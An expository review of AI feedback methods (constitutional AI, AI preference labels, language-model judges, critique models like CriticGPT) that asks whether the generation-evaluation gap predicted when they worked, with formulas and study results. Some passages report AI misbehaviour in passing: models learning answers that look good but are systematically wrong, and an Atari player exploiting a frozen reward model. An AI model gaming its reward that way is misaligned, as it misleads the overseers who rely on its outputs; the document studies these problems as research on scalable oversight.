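# AI feedback, critique models and language-model judges: did the gap between generating and evaluating predict when they would work?

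## What did these methods need from a model, and how long did they wait?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard way to turn a language model, a program that has learned to continue text, into an assistant that follows instructions. People compare the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The results depend on how well people can judge the answers, and on hard material people are slow and often wrong. Since 2018 researchers have tried to hand part of the judging to a second model, or to the same model in a second role. Four such methods came into use between 2022 and 2024: constitutional AI, AI preference labels, language-model judges and critique models. In each, one model, the generator, writes answers and another, the evaluator, assesses them. None could work until evaluators were good enough, and it is unclear whether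 anyone could have predicted when that would be.

### How training on human comparisons works

The modern form of the method dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted simulated robots and Atari players to learn goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as a backflip. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, can use thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to reward all of it would cost far too much. So they showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each comparison took three to five seconds. A second network learned to predict these choices and then supplied the reward in place of a person. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did, and the experiments with real raters needed between 30 minutes and five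 hours of human time.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the scheme in three steps to GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. These rankings, split into pairs, trained a preference model, which gives any answer a single score.
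3. The generator wrote new answers, the preference model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the generator toward higher scores.

The second step turns a pile of opinions into a number. Write *r(x, y)* for the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*. The preference model treats the chance that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* as

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

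Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that people actually made as likely as possible. The third step also penalizes the generator for drifting from the model of step one, because the preference model only approximates the contractors' preferences and hard optimization can exploit its errors.

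Contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But two contractors from the group that produced the training data gave the same verdict only about 73% of the time, and two from a separate group about 77%. This level of agreement is the usual standard for a model evaluator, since it makes little sense to expect a model to agree with people much more often than they agree with each other.

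### Why human evaluation becomes the bottleneck

Part of the problem is the time human feedback takes. The raters in 2017 needed a few seconds to judge a clip. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review model-written code, and the median review took around fifty minutes. The comparison is rough because writing a review is more work than picking a clip, but training can need tens of thousands of labels, and they become more expensive as tasks get harder.

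Spending more money on review does not help when the reviewer cannot tell good work from bad. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists cases such as machine code, a large corporate network, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects may come too late to serve as feedback. By 2024, McAleese and colleagues thought language models had already passed the point at which typical people can consistently evaluate their output without help.

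A weak evaluator also does harm, because training rewards the errors it misses. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that if people do not check carefully, a model may learn to write answers that look good but are wrong in systematic ways. Leike and colleagues reproduce a small example from Atari games, in which researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new player against it. The player's score from the reward model went up while its real game score collapsed. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, a term that Saunders and colleagues trace to work by Dario Amodei and others in 2016.

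### Three proposals from 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, May 2018) proposed having two models argue in front of a person. Both models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and the person picks the winner. If the question is where to go on vacation, one model might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first then objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The person only has to settle the last point in dispute and does not need to think of the passport problem themselves. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as a question for experiment.

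They support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. In the analogy, the person is replaced by a judge that can only do quick calculations, meaning ones that take polynomial time. Working alone, the judge can solve the problems in the class P. If a single model proposes an answer and the judge checks it, the pair can solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check but perhaps slow to find. With two perfect debaters, the judge can solve the problems in PSPACE, a class thought to be far larger. For example, the debaters might dispute how many primes there are below some enormous number. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent points to that half. They keep halving the range until they disagree about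 a single number, which the judge checks. However, the honest debater may need exponentially many steps to compute the right counts. Five years later, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addressed this with protocols in which an honest debater can win with polynomially many steps.

Debate needs models that can argue in ordinary language and find the weak point in an opponent's case. No such models existed in 2018, and Irving and colleagues wrote that dialogue systems remained far from human performance. They used two substitutes. The first was a search procedure with full access to an image classifier. It played both an honest and a lying debater, who took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to the classifier, which could not see the rest. The honest debater won 88.9% of the games when six pixels were revealed, while the classifier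 named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. The second substitute was people, who argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The honest player usually won, but this was informal play on a prototype website. Both games tested the rules of debate, but not whether a model could follow them in words.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, October 2018) tested iterated amplification, a method for training models on tasks that a person can neither do nor judge. The person breaks a question into smaller questions, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. The model must be able to answer a broad range of subquestions, and a second model must learn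 how the person splits questions and combines answers. In the experiments, a hand-coded algorithm replaced the person on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The models learned almost as fast as models that saw the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real questions, and they expected that imitating the person on realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model. Others studied the person's role separately. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) connects debate and amplification to "factored cognition", a scheme from the research organization Ought in which a person divides a hard task into manageable subtasks.

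The proposal closest to the later methods is recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues described in November 2018. It adds models that help people evaluate to the training scheme of 2017. To train a model to write a fantasy novel, a person would have to read every draft. Other models could summarize the plot, check the grammar and follow the characters, and people can train these helpers in the ordinary way because each task is simpler than writing a novel. Once trained with their help, the novel-writing model may in turn help people evaluate a harder task. Nobody had tried this. Leike and colleagues called it a research direction and did not know whether a helper's mistakes would grow from one level to the next.

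They did state the underlying assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. The common belief that P and NP differ supports this assumption. They also noted an exception: judging the answer to a yes-or-no question is about as hard as answering it, unless the answer comes with an explanation that one can check. This exception matters for everything that follows because much of what evaluators do is answer yes-or-no questions.

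### Four methods and their dates

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues wrote that several oversight methods "were proposed in theory before they were practically viable". They named debate, recursive reward modeling and market making, a related proposal by Evan Hubinger. Whether the same is true of the four methods that did come into use depends on what counts as usable. Here, a method counts as usable once it has matched or beaten, in a published test, the human labels or reviews it replaces or assists. This standard requires more than a demonstration but much less than reliability.

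- **Constitutional AI** gives a model a short list of written principles, the constitution. The model criticizes and rewrites its own harmful answers in the light of these principles, and then picks the better of two answers to produce training data. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, developed it at the company Anthropic.
- **AI preference labels** keep the training on comparisons but let a model make the comparisons. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested this at Google.
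- **Language-model judges** score an answer or choose between two, usually in order to rank finished chatbots. The systematic study came from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, describes a growing reliance on such judges.
- **Critique models**, or critics, describe in words what is wrong with an answer, so that a human reviewer can look for it. CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built for computer code, is the best-known example.

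| Method | Earliest statement of the idea | First published test that meets the standard | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | December 2022, Bai and colleagues | December 2022, the same paper | None |
| Language-model judges | By December 2022, when Bai and colleagues had models choose between two answers | June 2023, Zheng and colleagues | About six months |
| AI preference labels | December 2022, Bai and colleagues | September 2023, Lee and colleagues | Nine months |
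| Critique models | May 2018, Irving and colleagues | Summaries: June 2022, Saunders and colleagues. Code: mid-2024, McAleese and colleagues | Four years for summaries, six for code |

Only the critics took years to become usable. Irving and colleagues had already imagined a system that both answers questions and points out flaws in answers, but it is debatable when such a system became usable. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that people with a critic's help spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries than people without it, which meets the definition of usable as it stands. CriticGPT met a stricter standard by catching more planted bugs than paid reviewers did on real programming tasks. Still, McAleese and colleagues regard critique as only the first step of recursive reward modeling. They also describe the earlier tests of debate as a toy setting. Those tests mostly used multiple-choice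 questions about short stories that the judges had not read.

By contrast, Bai and colleagues proposed Constitutional AI and showed in the same paper that crowdworkers preferred the result to models trained on human labels for harmfulness. The training scheme was older, dating from 2017. As Bai and colleagues point out, the reward in that scheme already came from a model, though one trained on tens of thousands of human labels. Constitutional AI replaced only the human labels for harmfulness and kept those for helpfulness.

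The two dates in 2023 are less certain. Lee and colleagues credit Bai and colleagues with the idea of AI preference labels but object that the earlier work never directly compared human with AI feedback. That seems right, because constitutional AI both changed the source of the labels and added self-revision, so its success doesn't show how much the labels alone contributed. Zheng and colleagues had tried language-model judges in a blog post before their paper, and they cite ten other concurrent or follow-up works, so a test that meets the standard may have appeared somewhat before June.

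A method's publication date shows only that the method was possible by then. Models may have been capable enough a year earlier, before anyone tried it. Running the same method with smaller models roughly approximates trying it in earlier years, and several of these papers include such a comparison.

The 2018 assumption suggests a way to predict when a model could supervise. Leike and colleagues made the assumption about people, but it can also be tested on a model by checking whether the answers its own evaluations pick out are better than the ones it usually writes. The size of the improvement is the generation-evaluation gap. A positive gap should mean that the model's evaluations are useful for training, and so that it can supervise. This inference can fail, because the gap compares a model with itself, while usability depends on how it compares with people. A model could choose well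 among its own poor answers and still judge worse than any contractor. But a way to measure the gap was available in time. Saunders and colleagues published a method for comparing a model's ability to generate answers, detect flaws and describe those flaws in June 2022, six months before constitutional AI and about two years before CriticGPT.

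## How is the gap between generating and evaluating measured?

Researchers judge an evaluator in at least three ways: by its accuracy, its agreement with people, and how much it improves a generator. Only the last is the generation-evaluation gap, and an evaluator can do well on one measure and badly on another.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a known right answer. It depends heavily on which answers the evaluator is given. If a generator is right 95% of the time, an evaluator that accepts everything is 95% accurate, even though it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. For this reason, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) treats accuracy alone as an incomplete measure. Among the 21 models the paper compared, those that solved more problems also tended to be more accurate evaluators, but they did not improve their own answers more than the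 weaker models did.

Many tasks have no known right answer, so researchers compare the evaluator with people. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) uses the percentage of comparisons on which a judge and a person make the same choice. This percentage means little without knowing how often people agree with each other. Saunders and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other on about 75% of comparisons, so a judge that matches them 75% of the time does about as well as another labeler. If two labelers make mistakes independently, 75% agreement implies that each is right about 85% of the time, so a judge that never erred would match them about 85% of the time. The choice of statistic also affects which judges pass. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges, and 36 passed a correlation threshold of 0.80. Only 27 reached the top tier after a second test, which compared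 their chance-corrected agreement with the human average.

The generation-evaluation gap measures how much better the answers become when the evaluator chooses among them, which neither figure does. It is always specific to one generator and one evaluator.

### One model in three roles

Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to write answers, detect flaws and describe them, so any mistake it could recognize in one role should also be recognizable in the others. The main task was to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. To use the model as a discriminator, the researchers asked it whether a summary had a flaw and took the probability of "yes" as a score.

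1. G is the average quality of a single answer from the generator.
2. D is the average quality after selection by the discriminator. The generator writes N answers to the same question, and the researchers keep the one that the discriminator considers least likely to have a flaw.
3. C is the average quality after selection by critique. The generator writes N answers and the critic describes a flaw in each, even if the answer is perfect. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. The researchers keep the answer with the least severe critique, and an invalid critique counts as the least severe of all.

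In the main experiments, N was 2. Labelers rated quality from 1 to 7, looked for any flaw, or compared the selected answer with an ordinary one from the same generator. Even perfect selection can win only 75% of these comparisons, because half the time the better of the two answers is the ordinary answer itself, and that tie counts as half a win.

D − G measures how much the discriminator improves the generator, and C − G measures how much the critiques improve it. D − C is the discriminator-critique gap. When it is positive, the model detects flaws that its critiques leave out, so a person who reads the critiques will miss those flaws.

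Saunders and colleagues preferred best-of-N to plain accuracy for several reasons. It measures all three abilities on one scale, the quality of the resulting answers. It also works better when generators differ in strength. Labelers found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest generator's summaries but in fewer than 70% of the strongest one's, so a discriminator that always answered "flawed" would have much higher accuracy on the weakest generator's summaries. Finally, a discriminator can raise its accuracy just by recognizing hard questions, because most answers to them are wrong. This doesn't help in best-of-N, where all N answers respond to the same question.

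Best-of-N also approximates reinforcement learning on a small scale, without changing the generator. If choosing answers by the evaluator's scores makes them worse, those scores would make a poor reward, and researchers can find this out before they start a training run.

### Why critiques can beat the discriminator

The comparison between D and C slightly favors C, because a person filters the critiques while the discriminator relies on its own estimate. C can therefore be higher than D, even though a model should be able to detect any flaw it can describe. The critic can suggest a flaw that is probably not there, and the person checks it. The person rejects a wrong guess without penalizing the answer and confirms a right one, so that the flawed answer loses.

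The discriminator-critique gap can be negative even when a model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all. Given one of each, the model's discriminator picks the right answer half the time, so D is 50%. Suppose that, when asked for a flaw in a wrong answer, the model names a real one 30% of the time by guessing, and that the person always rejects its critiques of right answers. Selection by critique then succeeds in those 30% of cases and, by chance, in half of the other 70%, so C is 65% and the gap is negative.

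Saunders and colleagues also used artificial tasks, such as adding two six-digit numbers, in which a program with the right answers took the person's place. They saw negative gaps on some of these tasks and suspected this search effect, but did not investigate further. They expected the effect to be small for large models, because checking a critique is much easier than finding one and a large model could learn to predict the person's verdict. They also tried replacing the person with the model's own estimate of whether a critique is valid. Even then, critiques could have a real advantage over yes-or-no answers, because writing down a flaw may help a model reason and uses more computation.

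The relevant version of the gap depends on the method. A human reviewer reads CriticGPT's critiques, so the measurement should include the reviewer's check. Language-model judges and sources of AI preference labels work without a reviewer, so D, or C with the person removed, is a better guide for them.

### A definition for any generator and any evaluator

Two years later, *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defined the gap more generally and called it the "generation-verification gap". Let *f* be the generator and *g* the evaluator, which may be the same model. *J(f)* is the average quality of the answers from *f*. If every answer is either right or wrong, *J(f)* is the generator's accuracy.

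The evaluator gives each answer *y* to a question *x* a score, *û(x, y)*, and a function *w* turns the score into a weight. The reweighted generator produces each answer with a probability proportional to its old probability times this weight:

$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w(\hat u_g(x,y))$$

In the simplest case the weight is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest, so the reweighted generator is the old one with its low-scoring answers thrown out. The gap is the resulting change in quality:

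$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat u_g)]) - J(f)$$

Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers to each question, having the evaluator score each answer once, and comparing the accuracy of the answers kept after filtering by score with the accuracy of all 128. They chose a measure that requires no training because a model trained on its own best answers may improve for unrelated reasons, such as learning the answer format that a benchmark requires. The gap also depends on how varied the answers are. If a generator always gives the same answer, the evaluator has nothing to choose from, and the gap is zero however good the evaluator is.

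The gap has an obvious ceiling. A generator with 99% accuracy can improve by only one percentage point, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room that the generator leaves. Writing *J<sub>x</sub>* for the average quality on question *x*, and *U*<sub>max</sub> for the best possible quality (1 in the case of accuracy), it is

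$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x(f[w(\hat u_g)]) - J_x(f)}{U_{\max} - J_x(f)}\right]$$

where the symbol in front of the bracket means an average over questions. The division comes before the averaging, and this has an odd consequence. On any one question the ratio cannot exceed 1, but it can fall very far below zero. If the generator is right 95% of the time and the evaluator manages to keep only wrong answers, the ratio is −19. A few such questions can outweigh many small improvements, so the gap and the relative gap can even have opposite signs. For one small model on Sudoku puzzles, Song and colleagues report a gap of 0.04% and a relative gap of −0.61%, both close to zero.

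Others have used similar definitions. Lu and colleagues measure "verifier gain" for evaluators that only accept or reject answers. It is the evaluator's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) minus the generator's accuracy. On a single question, this equals Song and colleagues' gap. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which applies the idea to creative writing, defines a model as having a gap if, for some N, the answer it ranks highest out of N is better than a single draw.

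*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the same name for nearly the opposite measure. It defines the gap as the chance that at least one of several answers is right minus the chance that the evaluator selects a right one. A large gap in this sense suggests a poor evaluator, whereas a large gap in Song and colleagues' sense suggests a good one.

### The same judge with two different generators

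A case with one question and two answers is simple enough to solve completely. Suppose the generator is right with probability *p*, and it answers the question twice. Both answers are right with probability *p*², and then the judge's choice makes no difference. With probability 2*p*(1−*p*) one answer is right and the other wrong. Let the judge pick the right answer from such a mixed pair with probability *q*. The chance of ending up with a right answer is *p*² + 2*p*(1−*p*)*q*, and subtracting *p*, the chance without a judge, leaves

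$$\text{gain} = 2p(1-p)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A judge that picks at random has *q* = 0.5 and produces no gain. The relative gap is the gain divided by 1−*p*, or 2*p*(*q* − ½). The table applies one judge, with *q* fixed at 0.75, to generators of different strength.

| Generator's accuracy *p* | Gain from this judge | Gain from a perfect judge | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.160 | 0.100 |
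| 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.240 | 0.300 |
| 0.95 | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.475 |

The judge is the same in the second and third rows, but the gain falls to a fifth of its former size while the relative gap rises by more than half. The gain falls because a generator that is right 95% of the time rarely produces a mixed pair, and the relative gap rises because the room for improvement shrinks even faster than the gain. A reader would therefore wrongly conclude that evaluation had become much worse from the gains alone, or much better from the relative gaps alone.

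The gap thus mixes the judge's skill with the generator's. This is a serious problem for tracking judging skill over time, because larger models are usually better at both generating and judging. The generator's skill can affect the gap more than the judge's does. At *p* = 0.6, a poor judge with *q* = 0.6 gains 0.048, about as much as a perfect judge gains at *p* = 0.95.

In this example, the model has a positive gap but would still be a worse judge than a person who picked the right answer from 90% of mixed pairs. At *p* = 0.6, the person's choices would gain 0.192, compared with 0.12 for the model's.

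In every row of the table, the judge captures half of what a perfect judge would gain. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) calls this share the recovery rate. In the example it equals 2*q* − 1 whatever the generator's accuracy, so it is closer to a measure of the judge alone. In practice it still depends on the generator, because a strong generator's mistakes tend to be harder to spot, which can lower *q*. Song and colleagues give this as the reason why the gap shrinks when a fixed evaluator judges stronger generators. But the formula for the gap predicts some shrinkage as accuracy rises above one half, even if the mistakes are no harder to spot, so a smaller gap alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

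The measured gap also depends on how many answers the evaluator judges. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes systems that submit a random accepted answer and fail if the evaluator accepts none. Suppose the generator is right 60% of the time, and the evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. With one answer, the system succeeds 54% of the time, compared with 60% without an evaluator, because the evaluator rejects some right answers and there is no second attempt. With two answers it succeeds 72% of the time, and with four, 81%. More answers barely help after that, because only 82% of accepted answers are right. Gaps from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Saunders and colleagues chose between two answers in their main results, while Song and colleagues filtered 128.

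### Ranking answers to one question

In the worked example, *q* describes a choice between two answers to the same question. Accuracy on a whole benchmark usually pools verdicts on many questions, so it can be high even when *q* is no better than chance. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* with two questions and ten answers to each. The evaluator gives a score of one to all ten answers to the first question, nine of which are right, and a score of zero to all ten answers to the second, only one of which is right.

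AUROC, a common statistic for such scores, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is high over all 20 answers, at 0.9, but only 0.5 within each question, because every answer to the same question has the same score. The scores distinguish the easy question from the hard one but are useless for choosing an answer to either. AUROC calculated within one question equals the *q* of the worked example if the judge breaks ties by tossing a coin.

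Precision pooled over questions has the same weakness. In this example, an evaluator that accepted only the answers scored one would have a precision of 90%, against a generator accuracy of 50%, yet would not improve the answers to either question. Lu and colleagues checked their measure, verifier gain, against real selection. In 144 pairings of generators and evaluators, they sampled answers until the evaluator accepted one, for up to ten attempts. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and did so better as the number of attempts rose.

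Zhou and colleagues scored answers by a model's certainty, meaning how strongly its probabilities favored particular next words as it wrote. They tested five models with four versions of the score. In all 20 combinations, the score separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, found that calibration, the usual test of confidence scores, can favor the wrong method. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The researchers obtained scores from nine models by four methods, and used them to weight a vote among several answers to the same question. The best-calibrated method helped the vote least. It needed 10% fewer answers than an unweighted vote to reach the same accuracy,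 while the most helpful method needed 46% fewer.

A measure that Taubenfeld and colleagues call within-question discrimination did match the savings. They pair each right answer with each wrong answer to the same question and count how often the right one has the higher score. The right answer scored higher in 52.2% of pairs with the best-calibrated method and in 62.3% with the most helpful one. Four methods are too few to show that the measure always predicts usefulness, but there is a good mathematical reason to expect it. Questions with a balanced mix of right and wrong answers supply the most pairs, and choosing between two answers can also gain the most on these questions. If ties count as half, the formula from the worked example therefore holds for a whole set of questions, with this measure as *q* and *p*(1−*p*) averaged over the questions.

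Landesberg found the same problem in a recent judge, GPT-5, which scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Using the judge to choose answers recovered just 21% of the possible gain. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, and these differences don't help with choosing among answers to the same prompt.

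Part of the loss came from the way the judge gave its scores. The judge could use any number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them, so two-thirds of the pairs ended in a tie. When Landesberg asked the same judge to compare two answers directly, recovery on a matched set of pairs rose from 21% to 61%. But with four answers and a fixed budget of computation, direct comparison did worse than separate scores. The study is also limited because the reference scores are only a stand-in for quality and the four answers came from different models or instructions. A pilot that drew all its answers from one generator, as Saunders and colleagues did, covered just 24 prompts.

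The choice of answers can change the result as much as the choice of judge. When Landesberg kept the same judge but added deliberately unhelpful answers to the test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21% to 67%.

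## What did measurements show before the methods worked?

Between October 2021 and July 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published two papers on how well language models evaluate answers. These papers show what a researcher could have known in late 2022, shortly before constitutional AI appeared. Only one, by Saunders and colleagues, tested a method in the form later used. The other three studied other kinds of evaluators, so a forecaster would have had to guess how far their results applied to the later methods.

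### October 2021: choosing among solutions to math problems

Language models in 2021 often failed at math word problems that a bright middle school student can solve. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 such problems, and tested whether a model does better when it writes many solutions and a second model picks one. The researchers expected it to, partly because they considered checking a solution simpler than producing one.

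1. A generator trained on 7,500 of the problems. It made only two passes over them, because longer training made its solutions too similar to each other.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. A solution counted as correct if it reached the right final answer, even by flawed reasoning.
3. A discriminator, which the researchers called a verifier, learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.
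4. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each test problem, and the researchers kept the one with the highest estimate.

The baseline was a model that trained on the same problems and wrote one solution to each. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a discriminator of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter baseline, so adding the discriminator helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in size. The comparison slightly favors the smaller pair, because writing 100 solutions with the small model takes more computation than writing one with the large model. From the baseline's trend, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model without a discriminator would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of the problems, over 50,000 times as many as their largest model had.

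The discriminator's benefit depended on the amount of training data. With few problems it did not help, probably because it memorized the right answers before it learned to recognize sound reasoning. The 175-billion-parameter discriminators needed fewer problems than the small ones to overtake the baseline. Larger models therefore seemed to learn evaluation from fewer examples, which was encouraging for efforts to replace human labels.

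The discriminators' skill also seemed shallow. They worked well even when they were much smaller than the generator, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that they often relied on coarse heuristics instead of checking the reasoning. With the 6-billion-parameter models, choosing from more solutions raised accuracy up to about 400 solutions and lowered it after that. This suggests that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the discriminator scores too highly.

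For a forecaster, the main limitation was that the labels depended on known answers. Each discriminator learned from up to 750,000 solutions that a program had compared with a known answer, and no such answer exists for whether a reply is harmless or a summary is good. Later papers such as *V-STaR* (2024) call such discriminators outcome-supervised reward models, because they learn only from whether the final answer was right.

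### December 2021: picking the helpful, honest or harmless answer

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested judgments of this less clear-cut kind in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wrote about 200 comparisons between a better and a worse answer, with around 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a miscellaneous category. Bai and colleagues later used an enlarged set of 438 comparisons in the constitutional AI paper.

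The researchers did not ask the model for a verdict. They calculated how much more probable each answer *a* became once the model had seen the question *q*,

$$I(a,q) = \log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$$

and counted the answer with the higher value as the model's choice. Dividing by *P(a)* matters when the answers differ greatly in length, since a long text is improbable whatever the question.

Across models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, larger models chose the better answer more often. A prompt containing 14 sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant raised scores, and it helped larger models more. It also raised scores on harmlessness, although none of the conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request.

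The test was small, and Askell and colleagues did not try to separate good values from general ability. They found it ironic that the models scored best on honesty, since the same models made things up in conversation. If evaluating is easier than generating, we would expect a model to recognize honest answers but not give them. However, the researchers wrote the comparisons themselves, so the result does not show that a model could spot its own fabrications.

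Askell and colleagues also tested when training an evaluator helps. They compared preference models with models that had only learned to imitate good answers and ranked answers by probability. On three tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as choosing the better of two summaries, the preference models did much better and often improved more with size. On six tasks with only right and wrong answers, the two did about equally well. One of these tasks was to pick out Python functions that pass their tests, so the result seems to conflict with the large benefit that Cobbe and colleagues had found in math. Askell and colleagues suggest that their imitation baseline was stronger because the models had already been trained on a lot of Python code.

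The researchers first trained preference models on votes and edits from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on just 500 comparisons from the target task. The first stage significantly helped models with more than about a billion parameters, but not smaller ones.

Askell and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare the assistants in conversation. Ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers did not believe the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the workers' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly. If the researchers were right, ordinary raters were already struggling to distinguish the best models in 2021.

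### June 2022: critics and the first measured gaps

Saunders and colleagues trained five OpenAI models of increasing strength, each in all three roles. The models differed in more than size, so the researchers ranked them by how well each model predicted the contractors' work. The contractors had written more than 6,000 summaries of short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. The training data also included about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgments of whether a critique was helpful.

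To test whether the critiques help people, the researchers asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Half of the labelers also saw eight critiques from the strongest model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore, and they found about 50% more flaws than the others. When the model itself had written the summaries, labelers with critiques found at least one flaw in 78% of them, compared with 54% for labelers without, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. In an earlier trial, labelers found 0.74 flaws per summary on their own, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case.

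A longer list of flaws could mean only that labelers had accepted bad critiques. To check this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques labelers reported with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those reported without it, so the labelers found more flaws without becoming noticeably less accurate.

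The benefit was also limited because most of the additional flaws were minor and summaries are not hard to check. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a short account of the work for general readers, estimates that evaluating a summary takes only about ten minutes. The critic had learned from the same pool of labelers it assisted, so it may mainly have made them more careful.

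The researchers had less success in an earlier experiment, in which they gave critiques to people comparing two answers, the kind of judgment used in training with human feedback. Critiques written by people made these comparisons more accurate, measured against the verdicts of five unassisted labelers. Critiques written by the model produced an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

#### Larger models as critics of themselves

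Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries had fewer and subtler flaws. Even the best model's critiques were helpful much less often than people's. However, models that OpenAI had trained only to follow instructions, not to criticize summaries, wrote surprisingly helpful critiques when asked.

The researchers also had each model rewrite its own summaries, either directly or in response to one of its critiques. Small models gained little or nothing from either method, while larger ones improved their summaries. The larger models improved more with a critique than with a direct rewrite, but only if they first wrote several critiques and chose the one they rated most helpful. Writing eight direct rewrites and picking the best seemed to work at least as well, so it was unclear whether the critiques were worth the extra computation.

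#### The gaps on five tasks

The researchers measured the gaps on summaries and on four artificial tasks.

| Task | What the model writes | What a critique must name | Discriminator-critique gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | A summary of one aspect of a text | A flaw that a labeler accepts | Positive |
| 3-SAT, a logic puzzle | True or false for each variable, so that every condition holds | A condition that fails | Positive |
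| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Alphabetizing | A list of words in order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbors in the wrong order | Negative |
| Reading comprehension | Answers to several multiple-choice questions | A wrong answer and the correct one | Negative |

Selecting answers with the discriminator and selecting them with critiques both improved the answers, except for models that could not do the task at all. On summaries, both improvements may have grown slightly with model size, but the discriminator-critique gap stayed about the same across all five models. The gap may have shrunk with model size on most of the artificial tasks, but it tended to grow on reading comprehension.

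The flat gap on summaries was the discouraging result because it suggested that larger models would keep detecting flaws they did not describe. OpenAI called reducing the gap an important priority. But undescribed flaws may not account for the whole gap. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might recognize a labeler's writing style and rate a summary lower because that labeler's summaries tend to be weak.

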